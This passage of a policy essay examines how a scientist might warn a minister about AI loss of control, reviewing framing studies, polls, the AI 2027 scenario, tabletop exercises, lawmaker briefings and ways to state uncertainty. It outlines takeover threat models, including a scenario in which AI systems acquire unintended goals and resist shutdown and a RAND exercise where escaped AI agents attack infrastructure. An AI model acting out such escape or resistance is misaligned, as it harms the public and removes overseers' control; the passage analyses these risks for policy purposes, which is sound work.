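Starting with an everyday harm can make readers less willing to follow when the argument moves to a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from a group that wanted this effect. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners in the United States to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. They should add that it isn't conscious, explain that people are involved at every stage, and then present biased AI as a matter of justice.

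In focus groups and interviews, some participants who had feared that AI could take over seemed reassured to learn that it has no consciousness. Real-life examples of injustice shifted the discussion from existential threats to preventing harm. The institute counts both results as successes, but they are failures for someone warning about loss of control. The reassurance is also unsound, because an AI system does not need to be conscious to break into a computer network or resist correction.

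The focus groups included only 36 people, in six sessions in August 2023. The FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments included 7,867 American adults, but they ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so most participants answered before they had much experience of chatbots. Reading a short message about bias or human involvement changed people's average answers by roughly 2% to 7% compared with reading nothing. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases did more to convince people that biased AI causes harm when it also mentioned power. The researchers also asked about support for policies, but their published graphs show only changes in understanding.

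Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about AI catastrophe do little to reduce concern about everyday harms. The FrameWorks results suggest that messages about everyday harms may reduce concern about catastrophe, at least when they describe AI as a tool firmly under human control. A scientist who wants to start with bias and then discuss loss of control should therefore avoid describing AI that way.

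### Whether voters now rank AI higher

The campaigners want to put everyday harms first because they think this will make voters care more about AI. In their view, most people already favour regulating it, but politicians will not take on the technology companies until it becomes a higher priority for voters. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

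Support for regulation is broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. But when the institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned biological weapons and AI that evades human control. Most voters will evidently accept a law against catastrophic risks without first hearing about jobs.

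In late October 2026, AI was not among American voters' top three priorities for the midterm elections, even after the September warnings. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), lists the top three as the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. AI may still have risen a good deal from a low base, and 74% of the likely voters in the June survey expected it to become a more important political issue.

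A warning about jobs would connect AI to the economy, which voters already care about. Worry about work is also growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of workers feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The Annenberg survey found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Though large, both groups are minorities, and a voter who fears for her job may want a minister to protect it and have no interest in testing AI systems.

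### Whether everyday harms lead to the wrong law

A law that deals with the harm at the top of the note may do nothing about the harm that worries the scientist. In the formula *p* × *w* × *r*, *r* is the share of the catastrophic risk that a law removes, and a campaign about everyday harms may get a law passed whose *r* is close to zero. The table shows the law that each opening most naturally suggests. The entries are untested judgments.

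| Harm that opens the note | Law it suggests | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining or income support | Almost none |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits or parental controls | Little, unless developers must also test systems before release |
| AI systems that break into hospital networks | Tests of hacking ability before release | Considerable, since an escaping system might use the same ability |
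| Human extinction | Limits on building the most powerful systems | Considerable, if other countries take part |

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns might stall at age restrictions or warning labels, which would calm the public without giving the government any new ability to deal with AI. The campaigns might also provoke the industry into organising against them.

They reply that a narrow scandal can lead to broad laws. Anger about chatbots and suicide could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction, and say campaigners would have to make the connection deliberately.

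I find this reply only half convincing. The legal power to test and the habit of demanding tests would carry over from one harm to the other, but the tests themselves mostly would not. An institute that checks how chatbots talk to unhappy teenagers needs psychologists, while one that checks whether a system could escape onto other computers needs security engineers. If the law names only the first kind of test, the minister will have to go back to parliament for permission to run the second.

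So it matters less which danger the scientist raises first if the remedy is already drafted. A law that lets the institute test for "serious harm to the public" could cover both dangers, whichever one persuaded the minister to pass it. The scientist would still need to make sure the budget covers both.

### Using one worry to win support for another

The choice of which harms to put first also raises a question of honesty. Suppose the scientist worries mainly about loss of control but writes only about children. The minister passes the law, then discovers that the institute spends most of its money checking whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines. She could fairly feel misled, even though nothing in the note was false. She might also conclude that people who warn about AI hide their real purpose, which some politicians already suspect.

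One defence of the strategy is that people who want a law usually emphasise whichever true reasons matter most to their audience. Harm to children is serious in its own right, and a minister may support a measure for different reasons from the person who proposed it. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation, which is more open than hiding one concern behind another.

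That defence works if the everyday harm is evidence about the catastrophic one. A chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself shows that a company released a system it could not make behave as intended, which bears directly on whether that company could control a much more capable one. Job losses mostly show the opposite, because employers replace workers with AI when the AI does what they want. They also show how capable AI has become, which supports part of the scientist's warning, but they reveal little about control. Job loss, the theme that won the best-worst test, is therefore a rather poor way to introduce this subject.

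The scientist can avoid most of the difficulty by stating both concerns and saying which matters more. The scientist could say, "These powers would let the institute check whether chatbots are safe for children. They would also let it check whether the most capable systems could escape their makers' control, the danger that worries me most." A minister who supports the law for the sake of children will then know what else it is meant to do.

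### What may differ for legislators

All of these experiments and polls studied the public. In one experiment, researchers emailed American state legislators about AI, but they compared stories with expert information, not warnings about extinction with warnings about jobs. Kertzer's collection of paired experiments suggests that the public's responses are a reasonable first guess at how policymakers will respond, but there are several reasons to adjust that guess.

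Legislators choose between bills rather than messages, and they have to defend their choice. A minister who is already convinced about loss of control may still find an everyday harm useful, because she can talk about it to voters who are not convinced. She might prefer to talk to them about hospitals, for example, and keep her reading about the catastrophe private.

Opening with the most popular theme could also get the warning sent to the wrong ministry, because a technology minister may forward a note about lost jobs to the employment ministry.

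Responses to some harms also differ by party. In the best-worst test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of Republicans supported national-security testing of the most capable systems, compared with 56% of Democrats. A Republican legislator may therefore respond better to warnings about biological weapons or cyberattacks than to warnings about discrimination, a subject on which Colorado's legislators split along party lines. The parties hardly differed on keeping AI under human control.

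ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians suggest that some legislators will listen to warnings of catastrophe straight away, though nobody knows how the same people would have responded to a note about jobs. The scientist can read a particular minister's recent speeches and parliamentary answers to see which harms she already has to deal with, instead of guessing from averages. The minister's adviser can say whether any of those harms gives her a reason to want the testing law.

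## Choosing between a briefing, a story, a scenario and an exercise

After choosing which harm to put first, the scientist still has to choose a form for the warning. A minister can read an email in a minute, but a briefing has to compete for time in her diary, and a role-play exercise takes most of an afternoon. For warnings about AI, only email seems to have been tested on real legislators in a randomised trial. In that trial, emails containing a story did as well as emails containing expert information. The evidence on the longer forms comes mostly from the people who run them.

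### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they randomly sent one of six versions of the message, each with an invitation to a webinar that December. Some versions told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. A control version gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

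The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories and the expert information each raised engagement by about 30% over the control email. Messages about the economy and geopolitics did no better with either party than messages about social and ethical harms.

The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, a story would have added three more, but if only two had responded, it would have added fewer than one. Part of the increase may have come from giving legislators something more interesting to click on than a think tank's home page.

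The experiment measured interest in AI generally, not belief in a catastrophe, and it took place a year before the release of ChatGPT. A legislator who opens a fact sheet has only begun to pay attention. The story about Robert Williams was also true, while a story about losing control of AI has to be partly invented, and legislators may find that easier to dismiss.

Legislators engaged much more in American states with better-resourced legislatures, and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Some state legislatures sit for only one month a year, while others employ large permanent staffs. Someone with time to approach only a few legislatures might therefore start with those that have staff to read the material and no existing AI law to defend.

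### Whether a ready-made story changes opinions

In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing a personal story with AI changed attitudes more than reading an expert-written one. A third group wrote about something irrelevant, so we can also estimate the effect of the expert-written story by subtraction.

The result offers little support for using stories. Compared with people who had written about something irrelevant, readers of the expert-written story were about 0.06 standard deviations less supportive of science funding and about 0.13 more supportive of satellite security. Both differences are small and could easily be due to chance. The science story was meant to encourage support for science, so poor material probably doesn't explain the result.

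A minister won't write a story with a computer, but a scientist could get some of the same effect in conversation. The scientist could ask the minister what she would do in the first hour of an attack on hospital networks, whom she would ring and what she would tell parliament, instead of describing the attack to her. Nobody has tested this on ministers, but it is easy to try, and her answers may reveal what she doubts.

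### How *AI 2027* was built and who read it

A scenario is a longer story that describes, step by step, how the world could get from here to a disaster. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which a new non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as AI systems take over AI research, and it has two endings.

Four researchers wrote the content, drawing on more than a dozen role-play exercises with hundreds of people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, led them. An outside forecasting group supplied some of the estimates, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the result essentially "rigorously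 researched science fiction".

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, reached a very large audience for a policy document. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, according to a follow-up post. Its most prominent known reader in government is JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it and was worried. The interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

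People who follow AI policy disagree about whether that counts as success. A campaigner who wanted a pause could say that the scenario failed because Vance raised the usual objection. But it is progress for a vice-president to take the question seriously rather than laugh at it. The scenario seems to have got his attention and perhaps changed his beliefs, but he still seems to have doubted the remedy. A more detailed story about the danger would not resolve that doubt.

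The project also made it easy to disagree in public. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and it invited sceptics to bet. One sceptic bet $100 that AI systems would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. A sceptical adviser can at least see from such bets what would prove the authors wrong, which most warnings do not make clear.

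### Why a convincing scenario is hard to judge

Detail makes a scenario more convincing, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the longer story can't come true unless the shorter one does. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

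Suppose the scientist's scenario has five steps. AI systems take over most AI research, progress speeds up sharply, the new systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend, the makers fail to notice, and nobody manages to shut the systems down. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, every step will look likely to a reader. But the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

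so the whole story will probably not happen. A minister who finishes the scenario thinking that it is about 80% likely has made a large mistake.

A sceptic can misuse the same arithmetic, since splitting any prediction into enough steps will make it look improbable. The 80% for each later step must assume that the earlier steps have happened, and each step often makes the next much more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the others has 95%, the chance of all five is 65%. There may also be other ways to reach the same disaster. If a second, unrelated chain also had a 33% chance, the chance that at least one happens would be about 55%.

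The AI Futures Project left shocks such as a market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest out of its scenario because each was less likely than not. But if three such shocks each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%. For this reason, the project's median forecast was later than the scenario, which followed what the project thought was the single most likely path. Few readers will remember that difference, because the scenario's title contains a year.

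Steve Newman, a critic of the scenario, read it as requiring AI research to go about 250 times faster, and objected that nearly every part of the research would then have to speed up by about that much. If a tenth of the work took as long as before, the whole could never go more than ten times faster. The project endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems better than the best human researchers could do every part of the job, so the parts would not fail independently. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power could still hold them back.

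Another critic found that part of the project's forecasting model would predict very advanced AI within a few years from almost any starting point. The authors admitted that they had built that part quickly, and said they had relied more on a second model. Long scenarios are vulnerable to this kind of criticism because an adviser who wants to dismiss one needs only a single embarrassing error, and a longer text gives more chances to find one.

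A scientist who sends a minister a scenario should therefore mark which steps the conclusion depends on. The minister can support a law requiring tests before release without believing that a Chinese spy will steal the system in a particular month. Details such as the spy, the exact company and the date do no harm if the scenario still supports the law without them, but otherwise the scientist is asking her to accept all of them together.

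### Exercises for officials

Governments have long used exercises to rehearse for pandemics, and several organisations now run them on AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND began running in spring 2025. The players act as the American president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world.

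Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. They wanted completely different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They did not think the government could do both. They also noticed that the United States had no good way to shut down only the infected machines. It is useful for officials to discover such problems before a crisis.

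Participants in an exercise like this have two hours to decide what they would do if they were certain of the danger. The exercise therefore suits an official who accepts the danger but can't see a remedy. It is a poor way to find out whether the danger is real, because the organisers assumed that it was when they wrote the script.

The script also influences which remedies the players want. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) summarises three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these, criminals exploited an AI model whose developer the government had funded. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account. They concluded that governments need the technical capacity to evaluate AI risks independently, which is close to what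 the scientist wants the minister to give her AI institute. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten American exercises about an AI-designed virus, the top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. An official may be more committed to a conclusion that she reached herself. But the warner strongly influences that conclusion by choosing the crisis, and should tell the players so.

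Elected politicians have taken part in exercises too. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran one for members of two House of Representatives committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the politicians defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports to logistics software, and the agent shifted its attacks to the targets the politicians had left exposed.

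The players included the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Reporters had to leave before play began so that the politicians could speak more candidly, which is one advantage of an exercise over a hearing. The threat in this exercise was a hostile government using AI, so it may not have made anyone worry about AI escaping control. CSIS later recommended that Congress test draft laws in such games with think tanks like itself, so it has an interest in the idea.

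The exercise with the longest record is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from 2020 to 2024. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, but most of the players were already interested in AI. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in the field or were training to join it. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement already worry about AI.

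A game's outcome also depends heavily on the moderator, who decides what each move leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator's judgment was reasonable, but a player could go home thinking that the game had demonstrated it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game and push its stories in particular directions. They also say that running it has made them considerably more worried about an AI race.

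None of these organisers seems to have published a survey of officials' views before and after an exercise. RAND's notetakers recorded what the players discussed and what they wished they had. Those notes are useful for planning but don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had yet to evaluate their players. For now, the claim that exercises persuade officials rests on the impressions of the people who run them.

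### An hour in a lecture hall

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

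The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

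Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The expert group is too small to prove anything, but the pattern resembles Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that stories had more effect on people who knew less.

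The audience was very unlike a cabinet. People had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and half of the roughly 180 who came are missing from the comparison. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had no control group, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Soares also co-wrote the study. It is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move willing listeners a little, but almost no evidence of how reluctant listeners would respond.

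### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

Most ministers will never join an exercise or attend a public lecture, but they do hold meetings. ControlAI, a campaign group that talks to legislators bluntly about extinction, has reported more of these meetings than anyone else. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026), who writes on the group's behalf. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports having doubled the number of meetings since May 2025 without learning twice as much, which suggests that lawmakers' questions soon become repetitive.

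In Britain, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and it lists a former minister for AI among its supporters. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers backed its campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). These figures do not establish that most briefings succeed. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, and lawmakers who agreed to one were probably unusually receptive. ControlAI also needs to show supporters and donors that its method works, and there is no comparison group of lawmakers it did not approach.

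Besides gathering signatures, the campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, according to Andrea. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills from individual members very rarely become law. A signature suggests that a lawmaker believes the warning, or at least doesn't mind appearing to, and a debate shows that someone gave it priority over other business, but neither commits the government to anything.

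### Spending the minister's time

The table shows how long each form takes and what evidence there is that it changes anything. The times for emails, briefings and scenarios are rough guesses.

| Form | Time for the policymaker | People studied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a story or facts | A minute or two | About 7,300 American state legislators | More clicks and webinar sign-ups |
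| Private briefing | Half an hour | Lawmakers who agreed to meet ControlAI | Signatures, debates and a bill, without a comparison group |
| Talk with questions | An hour | 89 people at a Harvard event | Average risk estimate up six points |
| Long scenario | An hour or more | No test on officials | Unknown, though it found readers in government |
| Exercise | Two to five hours | Officials, analysts and students | Unknown |

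A two-hour exercise for 15 officials uses 30 hours of their time, enough for 60 half-hour briefings. Unless the officials need to practise working together, the exercise is a better use of that time only if it does much more for each person than a briefing would. The people behind Intelligence Rising have tried to shorten it, but Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it still takes four or five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. RAND's two-hour format, which needs no preparation, is easier to fit into an official's day.

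The scientist could sensibly start with a short email that combines a true story with a fact sheet, since legislators responded equally well to both. If the minister replies, the scientist can ask for half an hour and spend much of it on questions. A scenario is better saved for an adviser who asks how the danger could come about and has time to argue about it. An exercise makes most sense later, for the officials who would run the response, once the minister has said she believes the warning but does not know what her department could do.

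## Stating uncertainty without being dismissed

A minister who is warned about advanced AI will sooner or later ask how likely a disaster is. Nobody knows exactly, and the scientist giving the warning may worry that saying so will end the conversation. But to decide on a precaution, the minister only has to judge whether the disaster is likely enough to justify the precaution, which is much easier than knowing whether the disaster will happen.

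### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters and economists use a simple test, the cost-loss rule. A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

As before, *p* is the chance of the disaster and *r* is the share of the harm that the precaution would avert. *L* is the loss the disaster would cause, and *C* is what the precaution costs. Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest probability at which acting pays:

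*p* = *C* / (*L* × *r*)

Suppose a law on testing AI systems would cost $2 billion, the disaster would cost $1,000 billion, and the law would avert a tenth of the loss. The law is then worth $100 billion if the disaster is otherwise certain, so the threshold is 2 / 100, or 2%. If the law would avert only a hundredth of the loss, it is worth at most $10 billion and the threshold rises to 20%. (Discounting a loss five years away at 3% a year would raise the first threshold only to about 2.3%.)

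The table shows the expected gain from each version of the law, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its cost.

| Chance of disaster | Law averts a tenth | Law averts a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.5 | −1.95 |
| 2% | 0 | −1.8 |
| 10% | +8 | −1 |
| 20% | +18 | 0 |

A minister who puts the chance at 10% should pass the first law and reject the second, though she is equally worried in both cases. If either the danger or the first law's effectiveness is a tenth of what she thinks, that law's expected benefit falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, which is less than it costs.

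A law that prevents less than 0.2% of this loss costs more than it saves, even if the disaster is certain. So a scientist who spends four pages of a note on the danger and one line on the law has probably given the law too little space.

The rule also lets a minister act before experts agree. Suppose one expert tells her that the chance of disaster is 20% and another says 0.1%. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the first expert is right, her estimate should be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. That is just enough to justify the first law, even though she thinks the worried expert is probably wrong.

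### Where the rule stops helping

The calculation requires a probability, and nobody can work one out for AI from past cases. Someone giving a warning could also abuse the calculation by naming ever higher figures, since putting even a little weight on a very high estimate raises the average.

One alternative for such problems is robust decision making, in which planners test a decision against many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it would fail, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) applied it to large investments that rising seas could threaten. The table above allows a crude version of this. The first law loses at most $2 billion and could gain $18 billion, so a minister might reasonably pass it without settling on a probability.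 But this assumes the $2 billion figure is right, and the loss could be much higher if testing also delayed a valuable medicine by a year.

The rule has a different problem when the disaster is extinction. If the loss is $1,000,000 billion, a law that averts a hundredth of it is worth passing at a probability of 0.02%, and nobody can tell a 0.02% chance of extinction from a 0.002% one. If the loss is infinite, the rule justifies every precaution that has any chance of helping, however expensive. A minister who notices this will rightly distrust the argument. The scientist can avoid the problem by doing the calculation for a disaster the country would survive, such as an AI system disabling its hospitals and power grid. If the law is worth passing to reduce that risk, the chance of something worse strengthens the case for it.

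Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) concluded that uncertainty about sea-level rise calls for a stronger response, although opponents of a precaution often cite uncertainty as a reason to wait. Suppose, for example, that damage grows faster than the water level and equals the square of the rise in tenths of a metre. A rise known to be 0.5 metres then does 25 units of damage, while even odds of 0.2 or 0.8 metres do (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units on average.

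This carries over to AI only in part. Greater uncertainty makes disaster more likely if a minister's best guess is that AI systems will stay manageable, but less likely if her best guess is already that they will escape control. Uncertainty about the remedy doesn't help the scientist's case either, because the law may do less than expected or cause harm of its own.

### Numbers or words

A scientist could write that a disaster is "unlikely but possible", or that its chance is about 5%. Many experts prefer words, partly because a number can suggest more precision than their estimates have. But readers take the same words to mean very different things.

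Officials, like the public, can interpret the same expression of probability differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had supervised the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "unlikely" a chance below 33%, and each report includes a table of the definitions. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of this system with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.

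In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. A group given the IPCC's definitions in a table still misread the terms, but another group did better when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* says the share of readings that matched the definitions rose from 27% to 40%. Including the numbers helped, but most readings were still wrong.

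Scientists should put the numerical probability next to the word it defines, such as "likely", rather than in an appendix. Budescu also recommends letting authors give a narrower range than the standard one when the evidence supports it.

Someone who gives a number must still decide whether to admit that it could be wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how such admissions affect trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

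Across the four experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15), and the vague sentence lowered it much more (*d* = −0.55). The range barely affected trust in the people who produced the number (*d* = −0.03), while the vague sentence lowered it a little (*d* = −0.21). People who disliked immigration reacted to uncertainty about migration figures in much the same way as people who welcomed it, which is encouraging for anyone writing about a divisive subject.

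In the experiments, adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a figure as uncertain, so a scientist who relies on such words has not really disclosed any uncertainty. In the third experiment, a range worked best alongside a central figure. When an article said that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", readers trusted this less than a single figure of 116,000. When it gave 116,000 with the same range in brackets, trust hardly fell, even though the range was very wide.

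Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered a survey. The article told some readers that the rate was 3.9% and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

All these numbers described the present or the recent past, and the results may differ for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reviews mixed results on numerical uncertainty, including a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths in which a range lowered general trust in scientists compared with a single number. A scientist who gives a minister a range may therefore lose a little trust. Giving a single figure that turns out wrong would probably lose more, though these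 experiments did not follow people long enough to find out.

### Admitting what nobody can know

Some uncertainties can't be expressed as a range. A scientist may be able to estimate the chance that an AI system will escape its makers' control, but have no idea what it would do next.

The closest experiment concerns sea level. De Witte (2019), in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, describes a study by Lauren Howe and colleagues with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read that scientists expected the oceans to rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet. The share with high trust in the scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the group that saw both extremes. That group also thought the problem more serious, according to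 Howe's own account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This wiped out the gain, and high trust fell to 4.9 points below its level among people who had read only the plain estimate. The results were similar across parties and education levels.

The simplest explanation is that a range shows scientists have some idea how uncertain they are, whereas "unpredictable" suggests they don't. But the sentence about storms also introduced a new danger, and people may have reacted to that.

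The scientist should still disclose what can't be measured. If the minister discovers the omission later, she will have good reason to distrust the rest of the note. The scientist can instead separate what is unknown from what the decision depends on. At the end of a note, "Nobody can predict what an escaped system would do" sounds like a confession of ignorance. It is more useful if the scientist then explains that the proposed test checks whether the system can escape at all, so the test doesn't depend on that prediction.

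### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A government can use a rough probability to decide on its own testing law. Uncertainty is harder to handle when governments need one another's help, because not knowing where a danger begins can ruin their cooperation even if they all believe the danger is real.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) showed this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an experiment with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute to the group by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15. The students could first propose a group target and pledge their own share, but neither was binding.

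When groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, eight out of ten avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 made the loss certain. The other four left its chance at 80% or more, and all four suffered it.

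The incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold is known, a student who drops out brings disaster on the whole group and loses €15 too. When it is unknown, each extra chip between 100 and 200 cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The game also paid every member €0.05 for each chip, so an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. Everyone would be better off if all ten bought the chips, but each student does better by leaving it to the others.

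Better science helps only if it is very precise. In a later experiment by the same researchers, no group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and four out of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a more realistic version of the game, in which 240 people played over ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold between $108 and $132 raised the average total contribution to $124, from $101 without a warning, while one that put it between $84 and $156 made no clear difference. The more precise warning raised the average chance of avoiding disaster only from 42% to 61%, and with ten groups in each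 condition, that difference could be due to chance. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffers especially badly when players don't know the odds of each possible threshold.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its makers lose control of it, or the odds of that at each level of capability, so a treaty that relied on fear of reaching that level would probably meet the same difficulty. Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments, but their pledges fell short as climate pledges have. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest treaties that change the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that don't join, as the agreement to protect the ozone layer did.

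A scientist who wants a treaty would do better to propose a measurable limit and say openly that governments would be choosing it for convenience, much as they choose speed limits. Inventing a precise danger line would be dishonest, and the first system to cross it harmlessly would discredit the treaty. The scientist can also spend less effort on showing exactly how bad the disaster would be, since uncertainty about that did not stop the students from cooperating.

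### How far apart the experts are

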